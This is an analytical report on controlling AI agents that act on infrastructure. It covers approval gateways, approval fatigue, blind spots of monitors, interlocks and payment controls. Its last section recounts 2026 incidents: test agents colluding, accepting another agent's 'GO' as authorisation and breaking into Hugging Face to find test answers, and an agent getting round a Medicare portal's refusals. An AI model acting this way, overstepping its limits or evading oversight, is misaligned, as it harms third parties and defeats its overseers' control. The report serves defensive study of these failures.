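hold     a command that cites no approval, and ask the engineer on duty
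refuse   anything else
```

Suppose a line fails during the night.

1. At 02:10 the agent requests the voltage at six sensors. Reading a sensor changes nothing on the grid, so the gateway allows it.
2. At 02:11 the agent drafts a plan to supply the district from another line, starting with breaker 14. The gateway allows this too, because a draft moves no equipment.
3. At 02:12 the agent sends the command "open breaker 14". The command cites no approval, so the gateway holds it. It shows the engineer on duty the exact command, the plan and a network diagram from the distributor's own systems.
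4. At 02:15 the engineer signs approval 882 with her physical key. It covers one opening of breaker 14 between 02:15 and 02:25.
5. The gateway attaches the approval to the waiting command and checks the signature, the duty roster, the breaker, the operation and the time. It marks approval 882 as used and then sends the command. The breaker opens.
6. At 02:16 the agent sends "open breaker 14, approval 882", perhaps because it missed the confirmation. The approval has already served its purpose, so the gateway refuses and returns the reason.

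The gateway marks the approval as used before it sends the command, so two copies of the same approval arriving at the same moment can't both succeed. If the gateway crashes between these steps, the breaker doesn't move and the engineer has to sign again.

The gateway refuses the repeated command even though the breaker is already open, because if the same command arrived at 02:24, after a crew had restored the line and closed the breaker, it would black out the district again. The gateway also checks everything at the moment of sending, even if the engineer signed only seconds earlier. A relay may have disconnected a nearby line in the meantime, which cancels the approval.

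The signature must also be for the same command that the gateway sends. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points to research on "approval laundering", in which a user approves one action and the system executes another. Here the gateway stores the held command and compares it with the signed record, so it would refuse the command if an agent changed 14 to 41 after the signature. The agent is also not permitted to write to the list of approvals.

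### Seventeen hours of approvals a day

An engineer can easily read one request at two in the morning. But if the agent sends 2,000 commands a day and an engineer spends 30 seconds on each, which is barely enough time to find a breaker on a diagram, the reviews would take nearly 17 hours. Two people could spend full eight-hour shifts on approvals and still not finish.

People who face such a queue tend to stop reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents worked on users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, for instance by showing a command to run a set-up script but not what the script would do.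 Some reports fall into both groups. All 290 reports describe something that went wrong, so they can't show how often review prevents harm.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, each treat this "approval fatigue" as a core weakness. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit the fatigue by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. Its evidence on experienced users is less clear. Anthropic's measurements suggest that they approve actions automatically more often than beginners but also interrupt their agents more often, so some may have switched from approving each action to supervising by interruption. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than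 from growing trust.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a reviewer for approval can make a guard less safe. In its invented example, one guard sends its reviewer five actions and another sends hundreds. The reviewer with five requests reads each one, but the other is clicking "approve" out of habit by the three-hundredth, and a malicious action late in the queue gets through. The example fits the incident reports. Grid engineers work under stricter procedures than programmers and may read more carefully, but a regulator would be unwise to assume so without testing them.

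The distributor therefore has to sort commands by risk and spend its engineers' attention where a mistake would do most harm. With invented figures for the same 2,000 commands, the result might be:

| Commands | Number a day | Who approves | Engineers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small voltage adjustments within fixed limits | 1,700 | One engineer approves the limits for each of three shifts, 10 minutes each time | 30 minutes |
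| Switching steps that staff can quickly reverse | 270, in 30 plans | One engineer approves each plan, 3 minutes each | 1.5 hours |
| Commands that energise a line or that nobody can undo | 30 | Two engineers approve each command, 5 minutes each | 5 hours |

The total falls from nearly 17 hours to seven, and each of the most dangerous commands gets ten minutes of attention instead of half a minute.

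The 1,700 small adjustments don't fit the specification, because each approval lapses after one use or ten minutes. An approval for a whole shift permits values the engineer hasn't seen, even if she has named the devices and limits. If the regulator wants to allow such approvals, it should amend the specification openly.

Products have been slow to adopt risk sorting. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared the ways agents ask for approval. Only screening by risk was claimed to combine low fatigue with high security, and no product in the comparison used it. Most products showed the raw command on a single line. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the only alternative to asking the user is often to have a language model review the actions, and the user may have little or no control over that model. Such a review doesn't satisfy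 the breaker rule, because a model isn't a person.

The content of each request matters as well as the number. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action can be undone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is a real safeguard only if that person can "independently see into the loop". At the distributor, the network diagram should therefore come from the control room's own systems, since a diagram from the agent could contain the same error as its plan. The engineer should also be able to correct a request. Amazon's agent service has one mode that lets a person confirm an action and another that lets them change its parameters first.

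### What a correct monitor still lets through

Even a bug-free monitor can check only the actions that pass through it. FORGE checks the tool calls and web requests that its developers instrumented, but it misses code that opens a raw network connection. Progent is easiest to install as a separate server in front of the agent's tools, but that setup can't check tools built into the agent. Kairos catches such actions at the edge of its virtual machine, but it assumes that the machine has no other exits, which someone has to check at every site. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) instead describes infrastructure that accepts only the monitor's credentials, so an agent that bypasses the monitor still can't change anything.

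An agent can cause harm through what it writes, even if it issues no command. The checks in Progent, FORGE and Kairos don't cover the agent's written answers. After FORGE had blocked the forbidden tool calls, the few attacks that still succeeded on AgentDojo worked through the agent's final answer. Suppose the distributor's agent tells a repair crew that a line is dead when it isn't. The gateway would have no command to refuse. The distributor can block the agent from contacting the crew, and the crew can test the line before touching it, but neither precaution is part of the gateway.

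A series of individually permitted steps can also cause harm. FORGE can block one well-known combination, in which an agent reads an untrusted document and a secret file and then sends an email outside the organisation. But someone has to think of each combination in advance, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* notes that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Shi and colleagues say Progent does not cover attacks that use only the permissions a task needs. In the breaker example, the agent needs permission to draft plans, so an attacker who feeds it false load readings may get it to draft an unsafe plan that looks plausible, and the engineer may sign it in good faith. Simulating the whole plan with readings that the attacker can't alter would catch an overload, but it would not show that a repair crew had gone back to the line.

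*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another path when a user denies permission. This is often useful, but if the engineer refuses to open breaker 14 because she wants to keep the district's power on, the agent may propose opening breakers 12 and 15, which would also cut the power. Each new command still needs her approval, but she might not recognise it as the same plan. The gateway can help by showing her the commands she has already refused that night.

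Finally, the policy itself may be wrong, especially if a model wrote it. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules, which caught 87.26% of risky code in their tests. Some rules were too narrow. For example, a rule to protect critical configuration files might recognise only the files named in the model's examples. Others were too broad. When asked to prevent unsafe results from pouring liquids, the model banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Its driving rules prevented violations in only five of eight scenarios.

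*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when writing policies by hand, and because planted text may lead the model that updates the policies to loosen them. Progent's solver would flag the looser policy, but this safeguard also depends on a person noticing what is wrong with it.

When a model translates a written rule into Datalog, Palumbo and colleagues check whether each requirement has a formal rule that covers it and whether each formal rule has a requirement that justifies it. They can also analyze a finished policy before anyone uses it, for instance to find the conditions under which it would allow a sensitive action. Because the distributor has only five lines and a fixed set of commands, it can have people write the policy and use this kind of analysis to look for gaps.

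The analysis can't verify the facts the policy relies on. If the duty roster still lists an engineer who went home at midnight, the gateway will accept approvals signed with her key until somebody corrects the roster.

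## What can the owner of the infrastructure enforce?

A gateway in front of the distributor's own agent controls only that agent. A criminal can run an open-weight model on a rented computer, and a hostile state can train its own model. Neither will send commands through the distributor's approval screen. But their commands still have to reach the same breaker, and the distributor decides which cables lead there, which messages the controller accepts and who can lock the breaker by hand. A barrier at that point works against a person, a script or any AI model because it doesn't rely on the sender's good behaviour.

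Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several government organisations in Mexico, including the office network of a water utility serving Monterrey. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, reports that the attacker had shown no previous interest in operational technology. Claude found a server linking the office network to industrial equipment, identified it as a valuable target, researched the supplier's manuals and tried a long list of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further. The providers' safeguards had not prevented the break-in, but the server's login page blocked these attempts, even though it asked for only a single password.

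AI has so far changed the speed of such attacks more than their methods. On 30 November 2026, CISA warned that attackers were using AI agent frameworks against critical infrastructure organisations. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports CISA as saying that the tools exploit the same weaknesses as before, but against more targets and by more routes. The familiar barriers therefore still work, but an owner has less time to find gaps in them.

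### Stopping a command before it arrives

A one-way gateway, also called a data diode, lets data out of the control network and nothing back in. In a common design, a fibre-optic cable has a light source at the inner end and only a light detector at the outer end, so no software can send a command inward over that cable. Ordinary network connections need replies to confirm that data has arrived, so a computer on the inner side supplies those replies itself before passing the data across.

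With such a gateway, the distributor's agent would run outside, read copies of the sensor data and draft switching plans. An engineer would then enter the commands at a control desk. This enforces the breaker rule more firmly than an approval screen, because the breaker doesn't move unless a person operates it. But of the 2,000 daily commands in the earlier example, the 1,700 small voltage adjustments would have to go back to the automatic equipment that many transformers already have. Entering the other 300 by hand, at a minute each, would take five hours a day.

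The gateway blocks commands on only one link, so it doesn't close other routes to the breaker. It also can't stop an engineer from copying the agent's bad plan into the control system herself. CISA and its partners warn that if outgoing operational data is kept in a central store, an attacker could use it to design a more precise attack on the equipment.

If the agent has to send some commands itself, the distributor can put a filter on the link that passes only commands on a permitted list. This is fairly easy because industrial protocols use a small set of numbered message types. In Modbus, an old and widespread protocol, type 3 reads stored values from a controller, while types 5 and 6 each write a single value. A filter can pass type 3 and drop the other two. Basic Modbus has no way to check who sent a message, so without a filter a controller may obey any device that can reach it.

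A more detailed list can name devices, values and rates. It might let the agent set the voltage target of transformer 6 between 10.9 and 11.1 kilovolts, at most four times an hour. But "open breaker 14" is a normal command that the distributor sometimes needs, and the list can't show whether it is needed at a given moment. The distributor must leave that command off the list or have a gateway match it to an approval.

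An interlock makes an operation impossible while some condition holds. One common interlock prevents a breaker from closing while a switch connects its line to the ground. Another compares the electricity on the two sides of an open breaker and blocks closing if they are out of step, because closing it then could wreck a generator. Crews add their own interlock when they padlock a switch open before working on a line. Many breakers also have a selector that someone can turn to "local" to make the controller ignore remote commands. A padlock protects the crew even if the engineer, the agent and the gateway are all wrong in the same way, but not if the crew goes back to the line after taking it off.

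### Limiting the damage afterwards

Protective relays act after something has gone wrong electrically. If the agent closes a breaker onto a damaged or grounded line, a large current flows, and the relay typically opens the breaker again within a fraction of a second. That can save the equipment, but perhaps not a person touching the line. If the agent wrongly opens a breaker, there is usually no excess current on that line, so its relay does not act. If the power shifts to a neighbouring line and overloads it, that line's relay will disconnect it too, which protects the line but widens the blackout.

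Power stations, refineries and chemical plants also have safety shutdown systems. These have their own sensors, controllers and valves, separate from the equipment that runs the plant, and are used only to bring the plant to a safe state. If a boiler's pressure rises too high, the safety system cuts off the fuel, whatever the main controller is doing. This works well where shutting down is safe. An electricity network has no equivalent safe state, because switching off a district is one of the harms the distributor wants to avoid.

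As a last resort, the owner can operate the equipment by hand. In December 2015 attackers took remote control of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened breakers, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers manually and restored power within hours. In July 2026 hackers disabled a pump at the water treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that residents drew on a storage tank until workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow a couple of hours later. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that other utilities hit in the same attacks also switched to manual operation.

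Few operators could sustain manual operation for long. In a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain it beyond 48 hours. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) takes the figure from a report by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition (OTCC), an industry group that lobbies for more spending on operational technology security. The figure still matters for any rule that relies on cutting off an agent, because somebody then has to do the agent's work.

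The table compares the controls for two mistakes: opening breaker 14 while it supplies a district, and closing a breaker onto a line where a crew is working.

| Control | Wrong opening | Wrong closing |
|---|---|---|
| One-way gateway | Stops the command if the agent is outside | Stops the command if the agent is outside |
| List of permitted commands | Stops it only if the list omits that opening | Stops it only if the list omits that closing |
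| Interlock or padlock | Usually no effect | Stops it while the lock or grounding switch is in place |
| Protective relay | No effect on the opening; may disconnect overloaded lines nearby | Cuts the current after it has started to flow |
| Safety shutdown system | No effect | No effect on the line |
| Manual operation | Restores power, in minutes or hours | Too late for the crew |

No single control prevents both mistakes while still letting an agent switch breakers with approval. For that, the owner needs a gateway that checks approvals for the agent's commands, an interlock for the crew, and no other route into the system.

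### The joint guidance on AI in control systems

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners recommends a similar arrangement in more general terms. It advises operators to limit, rather than forbid, AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays. Where AI only recommends changes, the agencies suggest passing its advice through the operator's existing procedure for approving changes. Where AI itself rewrites control logic, they want a person to step in at points triggered by safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the equipment's state. An agent could therefore make many small changes between two such points and still follow the guidance, though each change would break the breaker rule.

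The guidance is firmer about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Its reason is that a model can invent plausible but false data and may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own. Safety here means physical safety, so closing a breaker onto a line where people may be working is clearly a safety decision, while adjusting a voltage by half a percent usually isn't. The guidance leaves operators to classify the cases in between.

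To separate AI from the control network, the agencies prefer designs in which that network pushes data out and the AI system has no lasting connection back in. They describe industrial networks with the Purdue model, which runs from level 0 (sensors and motors) to levels 4 and 5 (business computers). Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, for example to spot a failing pump, and language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on exported data. By that standard, the distributor's agent is in the wrong part of the network, because it sends commands to breakers.

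An owner may also bring AI inside the barrier by buying equipment that contains it. CISA and its partners note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. They advise operators to make suppliers disclose such features, to ask whether the product can run without constant access to the supplier's cloud, and to secure the right to switch the AI off. They also want every AI-enabled process to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control, with performance thresholds that trigger the change.

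The document's version history lists only the original text, but US agencies have since published related guidance. In April 2026 CISA and several US departments explained how to apply "zero trust" to OT, which means checking every user, device and message even inside the network. In May CISA (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA's counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain released advice on adopting AI agents. They warned of agents that gain excessive permissions and of gaps in accountability. The NSA issued zero-trust guidance for OT in October and cited attackers' use of AI as a growing risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

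These are still guidelines. In October the OTCC asked CISA for a binding directive on OT security. According to Greig (2026) in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, the request concerned equipment that federal agencies own, so it would not apply to a private electricity distributor.

### Which agent, and on whose authority?

A filter that checks only message types can't tell the distributor's agent from a contractor's. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose shared systems outside the agents for questions like this, and compare them to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer without retraining any driver. Three of their proposals bear on who may send a command:

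- Identity binding links an agent to a person or company who can answer for it, much as a licence plate links a car to its registered keeper. The name need not be public, and a trusted intermediary could hold it until someone has a legal reason to ask.
- An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent. It can carry certificates, for example about which tools the agent can use. If the agent splits a job among sub-agents, the ID can tie their actions back to it.
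- An agent channel is a separate route for agents' traffic. An operator can close it during an incident and leave the route for people open.

On the grid, the distributor could give its agent an ID linked to the head of the control room, and make the agent channel the only way an AI system can send a command. If the agent began following an instruction planted in a fault report, staff could shut that channel while engineers kept switching from their desks.

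An ID shows which agent is asking but not what it may do. Authenticated delegation adds proof that a particular person gave it particular powers. In outline:

1. An engineer proves who she is with her physical key.
2. She signs a short record that names the agent, the breakers, the permitted operations and an expiry time.
3. The agent sends that record with each command, signed with a key of its own.
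4. The gateway checks both signatures and refuses any command outside the record.

If the agent gives part of the job to a sub-agent, it can pass on some of its permissions but cannot add any. The log then records both the agent that acted and the engineer who authorised it, which solves the problem of an agent working under an engineer's login.

A signed delegation can still fail to meet the breaker rule. If the engineer signs "breakers 12 to 15, until six in the morning", the agent has authenticated authority to open any of them at any time before then, but she has not approved any particular command. The record counts as approval under the specification only if she narrows it to a listed operation or plan, as she did with approval 882.

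Inside one company, existing login and signature tools are probably enough to build all this. Between companies, agents need common standards, which are less developed. Chan and colleagues note that OAuth tokens, which many websites use to let one service act on a user's account at another, apply to a single service and can't link an agent's activity across several. They leave open when an agent should need an ID and who may look up the person behind it. In December 2025 CISA and its partners also listed a lack of AI standards suited to OT as an obstacle, since existing ones were mostly for office IT. The agencies' 2026 publications give operators further advice but don't make different suppliers' identifiers compatible.

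An attacker won't register an agent voluntarily, so IDs help against attackers only if the gateway refuses every command that lacks one. Even then, an attacker may steal an ID. Certificates are only as reliable as the body that issues them. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than those without it.

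### Payments as a control point

Banks and card networks also own infrastructure, and they could restrict even agents that have no connection to the power grid. Denton makes this case in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on a Bank of England staff blog that gives his own views, not the Bank's. He argues that agents become far more capable when they can spend money, because they can hire people, buy computing power or pay for advertising. Payments are also easy to count, and they pass through a small number of institutions that can see and block them. Governments already use those institutions to enforce sanctions and rules against money laundering.

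He suggests five possible measures:

- registration of every digital wallet that an agent controls
- tighter management of the software connections through which agents pay
- caps on an agent's spending, or limits on what it may buy
- alerts when an agent makes unusual payments
- powers, prepared in advance, to cut off agents in high-risk situations

People could still spend as freely as they do now, but an authority could withdraw agents' access. Denton counts this reversibility as an advantage, since regulators could relax the measures if fears about agents proved exaggerated. He responds to the objection that agents could use cryptocurrency instead by arguing that most real purchases still run through the regulated system, and that an agent must use that system to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. This argument weakens as more suppliers accept cryptocurrency directly.

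Denton goes further and claims that, for now, AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale. The Monterrey intrusion is a partial counterexample, because the attacker needed access to AI models, which a person can pay for, and the agent itself had nothing to buy. Payment controls could stop an agent from renting computers to copy itself, but they wouldn't stop one that had already reached a control network.

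Spending caps also don't ensure that the user has approved a purchase. Denton mentions a journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him to confirm. Any sensible cap would have allowed that payment, because a cap only limits how much an agent can lose. Stopping it would have required a separate check for the user's consent.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

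US financial regulators already require automatic checks at the point of entry to a critical system. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct access to the stock markets to have controls designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would take a customer or the firm past limits set in advance. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them.

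Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, broke the rule in 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened:

1. In late July Knight installed new code on the eight servers of its order router, the program that sends orders to the market. The code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it.
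2. A technician missed one server. Nobody checked his work, and no procedure required it.
3. On 1 August orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. The function had once stopped when it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting it. The server therefore went on sending orders.
4. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion that it hadn't meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million getting rid of both positions.

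Knight had controls, but they were in the wrong places. It screened orders before they reached the router, but the fault was inside the router, and no control compared the orders leaving it with those that had gone in. The account where the surplus trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked it to anything that could stop an order. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when volumes were high. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

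Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2013). Its loss was 38 times the penalty, so it had a strong financial reason to install the missing checks even without a regulator. A distributor has less financial reason to install such checks, because its customers bear much of the cost of a blackout. That strengthens the case for a regulator to inspect the distributor's gateway before an accident.

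The distributor should put the last check as close to the breaker as possible. A limit that exists only on paper, or that relies on somebody watching a screen, doesn't enforce anything. Knight also stayed connected to the market while its staff looked for the fault, so the distributor's gateway should disconnect the agent automatically when it exceeds a set number of commands or megawatts.

But the SEC's rule requires less than the breaker rule. It doesn't require anyone to approve each order, which would be impossible at 1,500 trades a second. Its limits let through a first wrong order that looks ordinary, but they prevent the next million. That is reasonable for shares, because a firm can usually correct a mistake with further trades, at some cost. Such limits would suit the distributor's small voltage adjustments for the same reason. They would not be enough for a command that energises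 a line, because the first mistake may kill somebody.

### Where the owner's control runs out

Much of the equipment is too old to enforce anything. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports the NSA's warning that older equipment may not support the security controls that are normal in office networks. An owner can put a filter in front of each old device, but must then maintain the filter and find every other cable that leads to the device.

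Small utilities may have nobody to do that work. The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, which often lack defences against attackers, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. Greig reports that the summer's attacks hit hundreds of systems in at least 12 states. Many of the devices should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with office computers. US officials suspected hackers backed by Iran, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. An agent with modest skills could get through such defences as easily as a state could. Disconnecting a pump controller from the internet costs little and would probably protect a small town better than any system of agent IDs, provided someone can still drive out to the pump.

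Safety systems can become targets. In 2017 attackers planted malware, later named Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The malware apparently contained a mistake, and the controllers shut the plant down, which led investigators to the intrusion. If the malware had worked, the attackers could have disabled the shutdown system and then caused an accident it was meant to prevent. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed reprogramming. An owner who relies on a safety system to contain an agent's mistakes should therefore keep that system off any network the agent can reach and check that the key switch is set to block reprogramming.

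Some of the equipment that can disrupt a grid belongs to customers, including home batteries, car chargers, rooftop solar panels and smart thermostats. Many of these devices take instructions from the manufacturer's servers over the internet, where the distributor has no gateway. If an agent at a battery manufacturer told 50,000 batteries of 10 kilowatts each to start charging at the same moment, demand would jump by 500 megawatts, and none of the commands would cross the distributor's network.

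Regulators can require some protection in the devices themselves. British rules for smart car chargers, for example, require a charger to wait a random time, up to ten minutes by default, before responding to a signal. For the 20,000 chargers in the earlier price-signal example, that turns the 140-megawatt jump into a rise of about 14 megawatts a minute, which gives the grid's operators time to respond. But whoever controls the manufacturer's servers may be able to change the software that imposes the delay, and the distributor would find out only when the load changed.

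## When AI agents broke rules in 2026, what was missing?

During 2026, AI agents entered computer systems without permission. The best-documented cases happened while AI companies were training or testing their own models, and unlike in the GTG-1002 campaign, no person chose the victims. In most of these cases, somebody had already forbidden the conduct, at least in general terms. The companies lacked effective monitoring of their tests, staff with a clear duty to act on early warnings, and a settled rule about whom to tell afterwards.

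### Three disclosures

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access, but they exchanged messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

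A month earlier, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach, he said he did not believe the agent had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

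On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. In May, Google's Gemini model also entered the systems of three companies during a security test, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian report based on Reuters.

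| Incident | Rule already in place | Layer absent or failed | Who noticed, and when | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Limits on the test; laws against breaking into computers | Isolation failed; OpenAI had not applied its usual safeguards or monitoring to the test | Hugging Face within days; OpenAI on 19 July | Monitoring of such tests; a duty to pause when a severe alert may be real |
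| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal, June | The portal's own refusals; no settled rule on notification | The agent lacked the usual safeguards, and the portal's barriers were weak | OpenAI by 12 August; the Australian agency only from OpenAI's email in September | Live alarms during training; Australia is preparing reporting rules |
| Anthropic models at three organisations, from April | Limits on the tests | Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly | Anthropic, which disclosed the cases at least three months after the earliest | A search of hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government sites, which found none |

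If the rules already forbade all this, companies need better enforcement and legislators have little to add. If the rules were unclear about tests, the limits of an agent's task or notification, better monitoring alone won't be enough. The Hugging Face case mostly suggests that enforcement was lacking, while the Medicare case shows more uncertainty about the rules.

### The limits were clear at Hugging Face

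OpenAI itself had set the limits on internet access, and Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. In the reasoning that OpenAI published in August, one agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, while another called it "clearly unethical" and refused to join. For at least some agents, this contradicts Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models may not have considered their work cheating. A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to what causes its behaviour, but these agents had enough information to identify the limit.

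OpenAI had a good reason to leave out one layer of enforcement, the classifiers that block attacks in its public products. It was testing how well its models could attack software, and the classifiers would have interfered with the measurement, as OpenAI (2026) explained when it admitted responsibility on 21 July. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because a program that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person needn't change how the agent performs until someone steps in. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents this way, but not this test.

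OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at catching that kind of behaviour.

Staff also had warnings that required no new technology. In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and some forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff opened an incident, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume, but the leaders handling the incident didn't realise that agents had been cooperating through the service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs and failed to act on them. Knight Capital's staff had also failed to act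 on warning emails.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning in all tool-using tests and reinforcement learning runs of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before July, runs continued when responders were unsure. Thirty minutes would be far too long if an agent had sent a command to a circuit breaker, but it might be fast enough if the agent had only begun to draft strange plans.

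Outsiders can check only part of OpenAI's account. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published a 91-page review, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. That period excludes the warnings in May and the six days between the break-in and OpenAI's first alert. The Decoder reports that METR wants more thorough investigations after such incidents. Investigators would search the training data for earlier cases of the same behaviour, and might remove parts of the data to find out what caused it.

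Anthropic's cases are harder to classify. A company that sets up a test wrongly has failed to enforce its own limit. But a model told to attack a mock company may treat any real company it can reach as part of the exercise, so the limit may be much less obvious to the model than to its developer.

### An approval from another agent

In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent about to run code on Hugging Face's systems noted that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead.

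This agent followed something like an approval rule but broke it by accepting approval from a party that had no authority to give it. The distributor's gateway would have refused that message, because it accepts an approval only if an engineer on duty has signed it. An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "ask before you switch", does not provide this protection.

Refusals by individual agents didn't stop the attack either. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages and about 700 that joined the attack. Some of the others stayed out on ethical grounds, and a few took steps to stop the transfer of private data. Similarly, if several agents can reach a breaker, one of them can open it even if the rest refuse.

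### Usage policies apply to customers

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, assumed that the attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model without any. In fact the agents belonged to OpenAI, which had built them. OpenAI discovered this only after it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, as Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

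A provider's usage policy, identity checks and account bans apply to its customers, so they don't cover a company testing its own model. The company that knows most about the dangers of the most capable models may therefore run them with the fewest restrictions. A ban on attacking infrastructure should cover developers as well as customers.

Meanwhile, other providers' safeguards hindered the victim, Hugging Face. Its staff tried to use hosted models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack, but the safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, and they advise other companies to have such a model ready before an incident. A distributor investigating a suspicious command at night would have the same problem with blocked requests.

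### Eighty-three days in the Medicare case

The Medicare breach took much longer to reach the people responsible for the system. In Australian time, the main dates were:

1. On 19 June the agent got into the portal.
2. By 12 August, 54 days later, OpenAI had recorded the breach, after a retrospective review of billions of training and test runs.
3. On 10 September, 29 days after that, OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
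4. On 11 September staff opened the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
5. On 15 September they confirmed that the portal had a weakness.
6. Nine days after the email, the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach.

Nobody at Services Australia had noticed the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The agent had also created a small test file on the server. On a device covered by the breaker rule, that would have been a change of state. If the agent had altered a relay's threshold instead, the wrong value could have stayed in place for 83 days, until a fault on the line exposed it.

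The limit was fairly clear. Albanese said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent, which then found a way round the refusals. The legal position was less clear. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's copy of a press report, says that the agent broke no current law. But it also reports that the federal police said they weren't investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime, which doesn't settle whether a law was broken. Hacking laws are usually written for people who intend to gain access, and OpenAI says it didn't intend to. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke wants the criminal law to account for what AI systems do, so that nobody can plead that they didn't know a system was dangerous.

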